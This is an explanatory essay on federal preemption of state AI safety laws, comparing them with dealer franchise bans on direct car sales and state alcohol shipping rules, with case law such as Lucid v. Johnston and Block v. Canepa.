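# State AI laws and federal preemption, compared with car dealer and alcohol distribution law

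## The comparison and the legal terms it needs

In the United States, the rules about who may sell a product, and how, come mostly from the states. States license car dealers and wine merchants, and since 2025 a few have put safety duties on the companies that build the most capable AI models. A firm that dislikes a state rule can challenge it in court, lobby the legislature that passed it, or ask the federal government to displace it. Such displacement is called preemption, and whether Congress or the president should preempt state AI safety laws became a leading dispute in American technology policy in 2025 and 2026. Sellers of cars and alcohol have fought over state rules in the same ways for decades, and their experience gives some idea of how such disputes unfold.

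### Three cases

Lucid, which makes electric cars, owns a showroom in Plano, Texas, but may not sell cars there. Texas forbids a vehicle manufacturer to own or run a dealership for the kind of car it makes, so new cars have to reach buyers through independent dealers who hold a franchise from the manufacturer. Lucid has no such dealers. In 2021 the state's motor vehicle department told the company that it could not sell at the Plano site. Lucid sued the officials in charge, and the Texas Automobile Dealers Association joined the case on their side. In *Lucid Group USA v. Johnston* (2026), three judges of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, upheld the ban, though two of them, including the one who wrote the opinion, said they doubted the precedent they had to follow. A dealer franchise law is a state law on relations between carmakers and their independent dealers.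 A direct sale, which is what Lucid wanted to make, is a sale from manufacturer to consumer without an independent dealer.

House of Glunz, a wine shop in Illinois, wanted to ship bottles to customers in Ohio. Ohio let retailers take internet orders and send wine by common carrier, but it gave the necessary permit only to those with premises in the state. Ohio defended the rule as part of its three-tier system, which separates alcohol producers, wholesalers and retailers and routes sales through all three. An association of Ohio wholesalers joined the defense. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio, struck the rule down in *Block v. Canepa* (2026). The ruling stands because the Supreme Court declined to hear Ohio's appeal, according to Alcohol Law Review's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Ohio's Retailer Shipping Case*. Other appeals courts have upheld similar bans on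 direct shipping, the delivery of alcohol from a producer or retailer to a consumer's home. Arizona may still bar out-of-state shops from shipping wine to its residents, as Libation Law Blog's *Day v. Henry* (2026) explains.

The AI developer in the remaining case can sell where it likes, but its reporting deadlines differ by state. Suppose it learns at noon on Monday 1 March 2027 that one of its models has caused a serious safety incident. It must report to New York within 72 hours, by noon on Thursday, under a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says Illinois also allows 72 hours, but only 24 to warn police or safety officials if someone's life is at imminent risk. California allows fifteen days, until 16 March, or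 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*.

"Patchwork" is critics' term for a set of differing state laws that a national business must obey at the same time. The state AI laws form a mild patchwork, at least on timing, because a company can meet every deadline by reporting everything to every state within a day. The laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Legislators usually define these companies by computing power and revenue.

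### State power and federal preemption

A state needs no permission from Washington to regulate. It holds what lawyers call the police power, which has little to do with police officers: it is the general authority to govern for public health, safety and welfare. Congress has no such general authority and must rest each statute on a power that the Constitution lists, very often the power over commerce among the states. So if a run of scalds alarms a state's legislators, they may require every electric kettle sold there to switch itself off at boiling point. (Kettles will do for the other invented examples as well.)

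When Congress acts within its powers, its statute overrides conflicting state law. The Supremacy Clause of the Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it. Suppose Congress gives every shop in the country the right to sell two-litre kettles, and a state with a one-litre limit prosecutes a shopkeeper for selling one. The shopkeeper can raise the federal statute as a defence in state court, and the judge has to apply it.

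The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) describes three ways judges find preemption. Express preemption rests on the wording of the federal law. If Congress passed a Kettle Safety Act that expressly barred states from imposing requirements different from the federal ones, the act would preempt the state's switch-off rule, however sensible the rule was. Congress can limit preemption with a savings clause, which Duke University (2022) defines as a provision that protects certain categories of state law from preemption. A savings clause in the same act might let people who were burned keep suing under state law.

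Field preemption does not require Congress to say that it is overriding state law. If Congress set up a commission to approve every kettle design, inspect every factory and license every importer, but wrote nothing about the states, a judge might conclude that the scheme left no room for state regulation. The judge could then strike down a state kettle licence even if it did not conflict with the federal rules. The Supreme Court has treated nuclear safety and locomotive equipment as preempted fields.

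Conflict preemption applies when a state rule conflicts with a federal one. If a federal regulator capped kettle cords at one metre and a state required at least one and a half, for example, no maker could satisfy both. The Supreme Court has found compliance "impossible" even where a seller could have stayed within the law by taking its product off the market. Judges also find a conflict where a firm could obey both rules but the state's would be an obstacle to what Congress wanted. If federal regulators deliberately let makers choose among four kinds of safety switch, a state that required one kind would defeat the purpose of giving them a choice.

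Preemption requires a federal law. One state's law cannot preempt another's, so the AI developer's three deadlines do not by themselves give it a preemption claim.

Preemption depends largely on what Congress intended, so judges have sometimes started with a presumption against it, under which state police powers survive unless Congress showed a "clear and manifest purpose" to displace them. The Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently. In 2016 it suggested that the presumption does not apply when a statute contains an express preemption clause, and the Congressional Research Service found that appeals courts then disagreed on the question.

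A federal law that sets a national standard may still leave states a good deal of room, depending on whether the standard is a floor or a ceiling. Suppose Congress requires kettles to switch off within thirty seconds of boiling. If that is a federal floor, a state may require ten seconds instead, but if it is a federal ceiling, the state may not. A headline about a "national kettle standard" could describe either law, though the difference is what would matter most to a state legislator.

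A moratorium is a ban, for a set time, on states passing or enforcing laws on a subject. Congress might impose one without writing a federal rule to fill the gap, but its power to do so is doubtful. Under the anti-commandeering rule, Congress may regulate people and firms but may not order states to pass, or not to pass, laws. For example, a statute that tells kettle makers what to do and exempts them from further state requirements regulates firms. A statute that only tells state legislatures not to regulate kettles for ten years looks much more like an order to the states. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) read the Supreme Court as requiring a federal scheme that governs private conduct. They add that when Congress has displaced state law in the past, it has typically put a federal rule in its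 place.

### Limits that apply when Congress has done nothing

Judges have also inferred a rule from Congress's commerce power that they enforce even where Congress is silent. Under this rule, the dormant Commerce Clause, a state may not discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it unduly. If a state let its own kettle shops deliver by mail but barred out-of-state shops from doing so, a judge would uphold the difference only if the state showed that it was narrowly tailored to a legitimate local purpose. Courts are more lenient with alcohol laws because the Twenty-first Amendment, which ended Prohibition, gives states latitude to regulate liquor. The Sixth Circuit explained that in alcohol cases, judges ask whether a discriminatory rule has a legitimate purpose, such as public health, and whether its predominant effect is to serve that purpose or to protect local business.

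Lucid relied instead on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantees of equal protection and due process. Under these guarantees, courts judge ordinary economic rules by rational-basis review, the most lenient constitutional test, under which a law stands if any conceivable legitimate reason supports it. For example, a state might forbid kettle makers to repair kettles, and a maker might prove that its repairs are cheaper and better than anyone else's. The law would still stand if the state's lawyer argued that makers might be tempted to declare old kettles beyond repair in order to sell new ones. The state would not have to prove this or show that any legislator had considered it, because the challenger has to refute every conceivable reason for the law.

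This difference in tests explains much of the gap between the Texas and Ohio results. The Ohio judges reviewed the state's evidence on inspections, taxes and underage drinking and found its link to the shipping ban weak. They would not accept speculation in place of evidence, though speculation would have been enough in the Texas case.

Federal antitrust law is a separate risk for people who carry out state market rules. Kettle retailers who agree among themselves on a minimum price violate it, for example. State-action immunity exempts conduct that a state has clearly authorised and, where private parties carry it out, actively supervises. The retailers would be immune if a state statute told a board of them to set the minimum price, and an official examined each decision and could reject it. They would lose the immunity if the official approved the board's decisions without examining them.

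### The routes by which a rule falls or survives

Opponents of a state rule can take five routes, and its defenders will usually turn up on each of them.

- In a constitutional suit, a firm or a customer asks judges to strike the rule down. Victory can disappoint. The Sixth Circuit noted that a judge could cure Ohio's discrimination by letting outside shops ship, or equally by stopping Ohio's own shops from doing so.
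- In an antitrust suit, the challenger argues that a rule, or the people running it, restrain competition unlawfully. Tesla tried this against Louisiana's ban on direct sales. An appeals court revived its antitrust claim in 2024 and Tesla later settled, according to the law firm Barack Ferrazzano's *Recent Georgia Supreme Court Decision Represents Latest Authority*.
- A bargain in the state legislature often produces an exemption, a clause that frees a named class of firms from a general rule. Colorado lets a manufacturer run its own dealership if it makes only electric vehicles and has no franchised dealers for the same line. Ohio lets wineries, in or out of state, ship up to 288 bottles a year to each household.
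- By act of Congress, federal legislators can preempt the rule, or leave it alone, or protect it. In 1978 Congress barred the states from regulating airline "rates, routes, or services". In July 2025 the Senate defeated an attempt to stop states from regulating AI.
- Through executive or agency action, the president and federal departments can sue states, issue regulations under existing statutes or withhold money. In August 2025 the government published the Department of Justice's *Request for Information on State Laws Having Significant Adverse Effects*, which invited the public to name state laws that harm the national economy. Among other things, officials asked whether existing federal authority might already preempt those laws, the National Law Review reported. A later White House order took aim at state AI laws through lawsuits and reduced broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul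 enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, from an association of privacy professionals.

The routes overlap. Tesla's lawsuit against Michigan ended in 2020 with the kind of deal a legislature might have made. Tesla may run sales galleries in the state as long as legal title to each car transfers outside Michigan.

### Whom a rule protects, whom it burdens, and who asks Washington to remove it

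An incumbent protection rule is a legal rule that shields existing sellers from new competitors. Its stated purpose is not part of the definition because nearly every market rule has a respectable one. Comparing the rules for cars, alcohol and AI requires identifying whom each one protects, whom it burdens, and who is asking the federal government to remove it.

For cars, the burden in the Texas case fell on a newcomer, and the trade association of existing dealers went to court to keep that burden in place. The dealers say they are not the only ones who gain. In NADA (2025), the National Automobile Dealers Association told the Justice Department that dealers of the same brand compete with one another on price, and that franchise laws help buyers with warranty repairs, recalls and service after a manufacturer goes bankrupt. The companies opposing these laws can also be large. Ford challenged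 the same Texas ban and lost in 2001, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, recently urged the Justice Department to act against franchise laws, according to the boat dealers' association (MRAA, *Automaker Trade Group Pushes Department of Justice*).

A law's effect can also change while the law stays the same. Small brewers complain that state beer franchise laws, which legislators meant to protect small wholesalers, now tie small breweries to wholesalers who may neglect their brands. The Brewers Association took this complaint to the Justice Department (*BA Submits DOJ Comments on State Laws That Hurt Business*).

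AI safety laws do not fully fit the pattern. Their heaviest duties fall on the largest developers, and a reporting deadline does not keep new companies out of the market. Legislators say the laws are meant to protect the public, and in *California SB 53* (2025) the California Legislature found that some developers' voluntary reporting was too inconsistent to do so. Fu and Phillips-Robins expected big technology companies to push for relief from state rules, whereas in Ohio a wine shop did. The laws could still favour some companies. Texas also says that it is protecting consumers, but two of the judges who upheld its ban were not persuaded.

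Some advocates already treat the three fields as one problem. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, objected to state AI laws, the three-tier alcohol system and dealer franchise laws together in its *Comments to the US Justice Department Regarding State Laws*. It made the usual argument for preemption, that a national business needs uniform rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, EPIC (2025), led 46 state legislators and civil society organisations in asking the department to withdraw its request for comments. EPIC and its co-signers called state policymaking "the backbone of federalism" and argued that a single federal rule would deprive the country of experiments that states can run at their own risk. Their letter doesn't mention cars or alcohol, and a signer could want every state to be free to regulate AI and still want manufacturers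 to be allowed to sell cars directly to buyers.

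## How car dealer franchise laws keep manufacturers out of retail

All fifty states have a dealer franchise law, but most provisions of these laws have little to do with a carmaker like Lucid, which has no dealers. The ban on direct sales was one of several protections for independent dealers, who were usually the weaker party in their contracts with carmakers. For decades it hardly mattered whether the ban also applied to carmakers without dealers, because almost none existed.

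### Why dealers wanted protection

In the early twentieth century, carmakers sold cars through their own stores, travelling salesmen, department stores and other channels. As sales grew, they turned to franchised dealers, who paid for the showrooms and let the makers concentrate on manufacturing, as the law professor Daniel Crane (2016) recounts in *Tesla, Dealer Franchise Laws, and the Politics of Crony Capitalism*.

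Most dealers were small businesses that bought from a few large manufacturers. In the recession of 1920, Ford kept its factories running by forcing thousands of dealers to buy cars they had little chance of selling soon, according to Terence Lau's *Dormant No More* (2025), which surveys franchise laws in all fifty states. Ford and General Motors did the same in the Depression, and a Ford dealer who refused a shipment risked getting no more cars. By 1956, according to a Senate committee report cited by Crane, franchise agreements typically let the manufacturer end the relationship at will and did not oblige it to supply any cars.

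Makers could also compete with their own dealers. Judge Patrick Higginbotham (2026), who wrote the court's opinion in *Lucid Group USA v. Johnston*, described the tactic in a separate opinion. A maker would induce dealers to invest in promoting its brand, then open its own stores and undercut the dealers while keeping the wholesale price high.

Dealers sought federal help against the manufacturers but got little. At their urging, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigated the manufacturers, and in 1939 it found some abuses. But it also found that pressure from manufacturers had produced intense competition among dealers, which benefited buyers, and it accused dealers of padding prices and finance charges. In 1956 Congress passed the Automobile Dealers' Day in Court Act, which lets a dealer sue a manufacturer in federal court if it breaks, ends or refuses to renew the franchise agreement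 without good faith. The act does not restrict direct sales by manufacturers.

State legislators gave the dealers much more. Lau dates the first state law to 1937. Dealers have unusual influence in state capitals, partly because states collect a large share of their sales tax from them. *State Franchise Laws, Dealer Terminations, and the Auto Crisis* (2010), by the economists Francine Lafontaine and Fiona Scott Morton, puts that share at about a fifth.

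Some states banned direct sales long after the Depression. Texas legislators passed their ban after several manufacturers had opened dealerships in the state. In 1999 and 2000, as more people went online, twelve states passed new bans or strengthened old ones, according to *Economic Effects of State Bans on Direct Manufacturer Sales to Car Buyers* (2009) by Gerald Bodisch, then an economist at the Justice Department.

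### The parts of a franchise law

Lafontaine and Scott Morton checked every state's law for four kinds of rule, repeating an earlier researcher's count for 1979. By 2009, all fifty states licensed the trade and limited manufacturers' power to end a franchise. Forty-eight barred manufacturers from forcing unwanted cars on dealers. Forty-seven restricted manufacturers from setting up a second dealer near an existing one, up from 27 in 1979, the largest increase of the four.

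In Hawaii, for example, licensing makes the other rules enforceable. Nobody may act as a manufacturer, distributor or dealer there without a licence, and a state board can revoke a manufacturer's licence for mistreating its dealers. A manufacturer that cancels a franchise without good faith must pay the dealer's legal fees, plus either damages or the fair market value of the investment, including goodwill. If a manufacturer does not deliver a car within sixty days of a dealer's written order, the board presumes that it had no good cause unless it proves a shortage or something similar. Lau blames such protections for the high cost of closing a whole brand, as General Motors did with Oldsmobile.

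Hawaii also bars manufacturers from pressuring a dealer by threatening to give a rival the same franchise nearby. Many states go further and let the dealer protest before the rival opens. A state board then decides whether the manufacturer has good cause to add another dealer.

The ban on factory-owned stores is a separate provision and may not be in the franchise law. Connecticut's franchise law might allow some direct sales, but its licensing law bars manufacturers from holding a dealer's licence, so they still cannot sell directly.

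### How the wording decides who is caught

California forbids a manufacturer to compete with a dealer who sells the same line of cars in the same area. Ford, which has dealers all over the country, would break that rule by opening a store in Los Angeles, but Lucid, which has no dealers, would not. Neither company could open a store in Wichita, because Kansas forbids any manufacturer to own a dealership or otherwise sell new cars at retail.

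In 2014, Michigan extended its ban on direct sales to every car manufacturer by deleting one word from its law. The law had barred a manufacturer from selling to the public except through "its franchised dealers", and Tesla reasoned that a company with no franchised dealers could not break that rule. That October, near the end of the legislative session, a state senator whose wife lobbied for car dealers amended a bill to remove "its". The bill passed the next day without debate. Many legislators later said they had not known what the amendment was for.

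When a franchise law is ambiguous, a court or licensing office has to interpret it. In 2023, Delaware's highest court decided that the state's law applied only to manufacturers that already had dealers there. The decision worried some Nebraska legislators, who considered a bill to prevent the same reading of their own law. The bill, which would have closed the state's only Tesla service centre, did not pass.

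Lau's survey sorts the states into five groups. The table shows how many states are in each group and whether Ford, Lucid and Tesla could sell new cars directly there in 2025. Like Lucid, Tesla has no dealers, but it has won exemptions that other companies lack.

| Type of state law | States | Ford | Lucid | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No meaningful limit on direct sales | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
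| Open to makers that would not compete with their own dealers | 12 | Not where it has dealers | Generally yes | Yes |
| Open only to electric carmakers | 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Open only to Tesla | 12 | No | No | Yes |
| Closed to all makers | 17 | No | No | No |

Ford therefore faces a restriction in 45 states, Lucid cannot sell in 29 and Tesla cannot sell in 17. This is the main reason published counts differ so much. Bodisch wrote in 2009 that almost every state prohibited direct sales, citing a 2002 compilation of 45 state statutes that restricted them. At that time the companies that wanted to sell directly were established makers such as Ford. The Fifth Circuit wrote in its 2026 Lucid opinion that seventeen states have provisions like the Texas ban. It took that number from *State Laws on Direct-Sales*, a list by Hartman and Shields for the National Conference of State Legislatures,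 which the court dates to 2021. They counted at least seventeen states that expressly banned direct sales, and at least nine more that let existing direct sellers stay but shut out new ones. By Lau's account Lucid could sell in about 21 states, not the 33 a reader might infer from the court's number alone.

Counting the states that allow direct sales involves some judgment. Lau treats Alaska, Hawaii and Idaho as open because their laws do not expressly forbid direct sales, whereas Hartman and Shields mark all three as unclear. Lau also puts Michigan in the Tesla group, although Tesla has to transfer title to each car outside the state. Calling Virginia "open" is generous, because a manufacturer may open a shop there only if officials hold a hearing and find that no independent dealer is available to run it in the public interest.

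### What the bans may cost buyers

Opponents of the bans cite Bodisch's paper more often than any other. They tend to call it a Justice Department paper, but the department published it with a notice that the views were the author's own.

Bodisch argued that manufacturers could avoid much of the expense of stocking cars by building each one to a customer's order. Dealers order cars before knowing who will buy them, hold sixty to ninety days' supply, and then discount the ones that nobody wants. Bodisch cited a 2000 report by a Goldman Sachs analyst, who estimated that building to order and selling directly would save $2,225 on a $26,000 car, or 8.6%. Better matching of cars to buyers accounted for $832 of the saving, lower inventory for $575, fewer dealerships for $387, lower sales commissions for $381 and cheaper shipping for $50.

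These are savings for the seller, and Bodisch wrote only that manufacturers could pass a portion on to buyers. The inventory figure also looks high compared with Bodisch's estimate, in the same paper, that carrying all the new cars on dealers' lots cost $890 million a year. Americans bought about 16 million new cars in 2007, so that cost was roughly $55 a car, about a tenth of the inventory savings the analyst expected. The analyst may have counted costs that the smaller figure leaves out, such as storage or loss of value, but Bodisch did not reconcile the two.

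Bodisch's real-world example was out of date when his paper was published. In 2000 General Motors began selling a small car, the Chevrolet Celta, over the internet in Brazil. Bodisch reported that online buyers paid about 6% less, though he attributed the lower price to tax benefits that the company shared with them. In 2015 a newspaper column, The Fact Checker, reported in *Outdated report on online car sales in Brazil* that General Motors had ended the scheme in 2006, three years before the paper came out, because tax changes and the cost of the distribution centres had made it unattractive. Bodisch told the column he had not known the scheme had ended.

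Stout and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *The Middleman Tax on Car Buyers*, put the saving at $3,934 to $4,992 on a $50,000 car. They work at the International Center for Law & Economics, which discloses that it takes money from firms on both sides of the issues it writes about. They reached their range mainly by applying the percentages from the 2000 estimate to today's price, adjusting some of them. This assumes that the cost of dealers rises in step with the price of cars, for whatever reason the price rises. If a tariff added $2,000 to the price of a car, their method would add $160 to $200 to the estimated cost of dealers, though the tariff would have changed little at the dealership. They regard their range as conservative because dealers now pay more interest on their stock than they did in 2000. They also repeat the Brazilian example.

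There are other reasons to doubt that direct sales always save so much. Fisker, an electric carmaker, spent 2023 building its own stores and then decided it would be cheaper to give dealers a margin. Elon Musk conceded in 2012 that Tesla could save a lot of money on construction by using dealers. General Motors plans to keep its dealers but expects to cut $2,000 from the cost of selling a car by moving stock from their lots to central depots. If that works, carmakers could get some of the saving Bodisch hoped for without direct sales.

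In 2001 NADA, the dealers' association, published a review of earlier studies, and its author concluded that franchise laws as a whole raised prices by an average of 2.2%, or $1,100 on a $50,000 car. That estimate includes the effects of limits on termination and on nearby rivals, so the figure for the direct-sales ban alone could be smaller. The ban seems likely to cost buyers a little, but nobody has measured the amount well. The larger figures are projections from a single analyst's report, published twelve years before Tesla began selling its Model S.

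Lafontaine and Scott Morton also looked at the wider laws. They wrote after General Motors and Chrysler, both close to bankruptcy, had announced plans to end about 2,200 dealerships. In Lau's summary, they concluded that the market for new cars would work more efficiently without the laws that protect dealers. Their argument concerns how hard it is to close a dealership, so it would apply more to Ford than to Lucid.

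In May 2015, FTC staff also wrote to a Michigan senator about a bill that would have made a limited exception to the state's ban. Higginbotham cites their letter, along with statements from the Consumer Federation of America and other groups, as evidence that consumer advocates think the bans are bad for buyers. The staff's view deserves some weight because they have no financial stake in car sales, but the letter is a comment on a bill, not a study of prices.

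### The maker with no dealers

Crane's main objection to the bans is based on the reasons legislators gave for passing them, not on these sums. In Michigan, legislative staff described an imbalance of power that left dealers exposed to manufacturers' arbitrary decisions about their contracts, and the ban on manufacturer-owned stores was part of the remedy. Legislators assumed that every manufacturer would have franchised dealers, as General Motors, Ford and Chrysler did, and Crane found that they never discussed one that sold only through its own stores. Such a manufacturer has no dealers to force cars on or undercut. Crane concluded that when a state applies the ban to Tesla, only the dealers' wish to avoid competition can explain it.

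Crane's account of why the laws arose is persuasive, and Higginbotham adopted much of it. But Crane overstates a little when he writes that there is "not a whiff of consumer protection sentiment" in the bans. When Texas passed its ban, legislators were worried about dealers but also about harm to the public if carmakers took over retailing. That second worry could extend to Lucid, though it is hard to see how a small newcomer would harm the public by running its own showroom. In his article, Crane also thanks people at Tesla for "many invaluable conversations", though he states that the views are his own.

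Musk also argues that electric cars may need a new kind of shop, because dealers who make their living from petrol cars will not sell electric ones wholeheartedly. In 2013 and 2014, *Consumer Reports* sent secret shoppers to 85 dealerships that stocked electric cars. Salespeople at 13 of them discouraged the shoppers from buying one, and few gave accurate answers about batteries. These results fit Musk's claim, but the shoppers visited only four states, at a time when electric cars were still a novelty.

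### The dealers' reply

Dealers argue that franchise laws make cars cheaper by preserving competition between dealers of the same brand, which would end if the manufacturer owned every dealership. A 2016 analysis by the Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank, reached this conclusion. The trade magazine Auto Dealer Today reported it under the headline *State Franchise Laws Benefit Consumers, Economic Analysis Concludes* and called the center independent. Crane replied in 2017 with *Why Intra-Brand Dealer Competition Is Irrelevant to the Price Effects*, where he wrote that NADA had commissioned the center's papers on the subject.

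Crane's point was that competition between dealers lowers prices from a level that a direct seller would never have charged. To return to the kettles of the previous section, suppose one costs $20 to make, and the number of people who will buy one is 100 minus the price in dollars. A maker that sells directly earns the most by charging $60, which gives it 40 customers and a profit of $1,600. If the maker has to sell through a single dealer, its best wholesale price is also $60, but the dealer then adds a margin and charges $80. Only 20 people buy, and the two firms together earn $1,200. Economists call this double marginalisation, because each firm adds its own margin without regard to the other's.

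If more dealers enter the market, they undercut one another until the price falls back towards $60. A researcher who compared towns with one dealer and towns with several would correctly find that competition between dealers saves buyers up to $20, but the direct seller was already charging $60.

The example leaves out the cost of running shops. With that cost included, the answer depends on whether makers or dealers can run them more cheaply. In this market, a maker that cut its costs by a dollar would lower its price by only fifty cents, so buyers would not get the full saving. A carmaker with close rivals would probably have to pass on more. The Phoenix Center's argument concerns the effect of competition between dealers, so it has little bearing on a company that has never had any. It is also hard to reconcile with the 2.2% increase that NADA's own author reported.

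Dealers have a stronger argument on service. NADA's *Direct to Consumer Sales* stresses that cars are highly regulated products, which buyers have to license, insure and usually finance, and that they must meet environmental and safety standards. Someone nearby has to handle repairs and recalls. Hawaii requires dealers to keep a reasonable stock of parts and adequate repair facilities, which helps buyers on an island. But a state could require the same of a factory-owned shop, and some states have instead used dealer laws to stop manufacturers from doing repairs. South Carolina does not let a manufacturer run a repair shop, so Tesla sends out mobile mechanics. New Mexico bars manufacturers from doing warranty work. These restrictions are hard to defend as protecting local service when they leave owners with fewer nearby places to get their cars repaired.

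The argument about investment is better, at least for makers that have dealers. In 2007 the average dealership had a net worth of $2.3 million, much of it presumably in buildings and equipment that would be worth less without the franchise. A dealer also loses the sale if customers take a test drive and then buy online from the maker. Bodisch thought makers would avoid abusing their dealers because they compete for good ones and have reputations to protect. He suggested a maker could pay the local dealer a commission on each direct sale, as the department store chain Sears did for its nearest store when it sold appliances online. But in another of his examples, the drugstore chain Drug Emporium tried a similar arrangement, and its franchisees took it to arbitration and won because their contracts had not reserved the chain's right to sell in other ways.

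In the 1920s, a maker's need for good dealers also gave dealers little protection, because they had few makers to choose from. There are more makers now, and Ford, General Motors and Chrysler, which had about 90% of the market in the 1950s, have about 40% today. Some dealers have also grown large. By 2009 the biggest, AutoNation, had a higher market value than General Motors, though partly because General Motors was about to go bankrupt. Yet the restriction on nearby rivals spread to twenty more states between 1979 and 2009, as the three companies lost much of their market share.

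A state can protect dealers' investments without banning every manufacturer from selling directly. A proposal published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests that states worried about manufacturers undercutting their dealers should bar a manufacturer from running stores only if it also has franchised dealers. Florida passed a similar law in 2023. Ford and General Motors may not sell directly there, but Tesla and Rivian may as long as they have no independent dealers. A carmakers' trade group complained that the law would make buying a car more cumbersome.

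## Why courts have upheld bans on direct car sales

Any state legislature could do what Florida's did and ban direct sales only by carmakers that have dealers. Legislators in Texas and Louisiana would not, so Lucid in Texas and Tesla in Louisiana asked federal judges to limit the bans in the same way under the Constitution, and the judges refused. According to Lau, as of 2025 no court had held a dealer franchise law unconstitutional under the federal Constitution. Most of the important rulings come from the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Since 2001, three vehicle makers have challenged Texas's ban there and one has challenged Louisiana's, and both bans survived.

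### The Fifth Circuit's rulings from Ford to Lucid

In *Ford Motor Company v. Texas Department of Transportation* (2001), the Fifth Circuit upheld Texas's refusal to let Ford sell used cars to Texans through an online showroom. The court accepted that Texas had a legitimate purpose in controlling the retail car market, and in particular in stopping vertically integrated companies, such as those that both make and sell cars, from exploiting their position. It relied partly on *Exxon v. Maryland* (1978), in which the Supreme Court let a state bar oil producers from running petrol stations. Ford argued that manufacturers have no special power over the used car market, but the court regarded the economic merits of the ban as a matter for legislators.

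Three years later, in *International Truck and Engine Corporation v. Bray*, a truck maker argued more narrowly that the Texas ban did not stop a manufacturer from controlling a used-vehicle dealer. The Fifth Circuit read the ban as covering both new and used vehicles and upheld it again, for the same reasons as in Ford's case.

Unlike those two companies, Tesla had no franchised dealers. It sued over Louisiana's ban in 2022, and in the Fifth Circuit's *Tesla, Incorporated v. Louisiana Automobile Dealers Association* (2024) it argued that a law against undercutting one's own dealers made no sense for a company without any. It based this claim on the Equal Protection Clause, which requires a state to treat people in similar situations alike unless it has a good enough reason not to. Tesla conceded that an ordinary economic rule need only pass rational-basis review.

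Tesla wanted Judge Jerry Smith, who wrote the main opinion, to treat carmakers without dealers as a separate group. Smith answered that the statute applied to "a manufacturer", so the relevant group was all manufacturers. On his approach, a carmaker that has never had dealers is a manufacturer like any other, even if legislators were only worried about carmakers undercutting their own dealers. A poor fit between the law and that worry is not enough to strike the law down.

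Smith then found a reason for the ban in the Ford ruling, which he read as concerned with vertical integration in general, not only with carmakers abusing their own dealers. Tesla said the state should have to explain why vertical integration is bad for buyers. Smith thought that would reverse the burden of proof, which lay with Tesla.

This made the ban almost impossible to challenge. Smith acknowledged that a judge may imagine a law's purpose, but that the link between the law and that purpose has to be real. If the purpose is to prevent vertical integration, though, the link exists by definition, because a ban on manufacturers selling cars stops them from selling cars. Smith listed people whom a carmaker with its own shops might conceivably harm, including other companies' dealers, but he did not have to explain how.

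Lucid tried to get around the ruling with an as-applied claim. Unlike a facial challenge, which attacks a law as a whole, an as-applied challenge argues only that the state may not enforce the law against a particular company, on that company's own facts. The claim looked promising in 2023, when the federal trial court in Austin, where Lucid had sued, distinguished Ford's situation from that of a maker without dealers, as Smith noted in 2024. After the Tesla ruling, though, Lucid lost in the trial court and then on appeal.

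Higginbotham wrote for the Fifth Circuit on 4 September 2026 that a company cannot revive a rejected argument by calling it an as-applied claim; it must bring different facts or law. Lucid and Tesla make the same product and sell it the same way, and Texas and Louisiana gave the same purpose for their bans, so the earlier ruling also applied to Lucid.

Lucid also argued that Texas treated it worse than manufacturers with franchises and worse than independent dealers. The judges rejected the first comparison because they had already decided, in Tesla's case, that all manufacturers belong together. They rejected the second because Texas counts a manufacturer's affiliates as manufacturers, and Lucid's shops belong to the same parent company as its factory. Lucid's own brief also described "vast disparities" between its way of selling cars and the franchised dealers' way. This supported its argument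 that the ban did not fit Lucid, but weakened its claim that it was like the dealers.

The judges added that Lucid would have lost even with a better comparison, because it could not refute every conceivable reason for the ban. Lucid also claimed under the Due Process Clause that the ban deprived it of liberty or property without a rational justification. It accepted that this claim would succeed or fail with its equal protection claim, since judges apply the same test to both.

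### The judges who doubted the result

Higginbotham then wrote separately to say the precedent was wrong. Like Crane, he thought legislators had passed these bans to stop makers from competing with their own dealers. A Lucid showroom could take customers only from other brands' dealers, which is ordinary competition. Higginbotham quoted a 1934 Supreme Court opinion for the principle that a regulation may be valid for one business and invalid for another, because its reasonableness depends on the facts.

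Another judge on the panel also had doubts, and thought Lucid had brought a true as-applied challenge and had pointed to meaningful differences between the two states' statutes and the two companies' businesses. But Smith's language about vertical integration was so broad that these differences could not help Lucid. A three-judge panel must follow an earlier panel's ruling unless the full court, the Supreme Court or a change in the law displaces it.

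Higginbotham also asked for more than rational-basis review normally requires. He wrote that harm to consumers must "extend beyond the hypothetical", while his opinion for the court stated the usual rule, that a hypothetical harm is enough. His objection to this particular ban is still hard to answer, but courts are understandably reluctant to apply his stricter version to all economic regulation, because that would put a great many state rules at risk.

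Lucid could ask the full Fifth Circuit to rehear the case or ask the Supreme Court to take it. The usual deadline for a Supreme Court petition was 3 December 2026, though a request for rehearing or for more time would have moved it. No public reports of either step had appeared by early December.

### The casket cases

Higginbotham also wrote that shielding an industry from competition is not, by itself, a legitimate purpose. The appeals courts are split on this question, mostly in cases about caskets.

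Tennessee allowed only licensed funeral directors to sell caskets. Getting a licence took up to two years of training in skills such as embalming, which have nothing to do with selling caskets. The Sixth Circuit struck the rule down in *Craigmiles v. Giles* (2002). Tennessee said the rule protected public health and buyers, but the state did not require people to be buried in a casket, and funeral directors were free to sell flimsy ones. They were also charging several times what they paid. The court concluded that the only purpose left was to protect funeral directors' prices, which was not legitimate.

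In *Powers v. Harris* (2004), a company that sold caskets over the internet challenged a similar rule in Oklahoma, which required apprentices to embalm 25 bodies. The Tenth Circuit upheld the rule. The majority thought that states favour local industries all the time and may do so openly unless a specific federal rule forbids it. One judge disagreed with this reasoning but would have upheld the rule as a clumsy way of protecting consumers. In 2015 the Second Circuit agreed with the majority in a case about who may whiten teeth in Connecticut.

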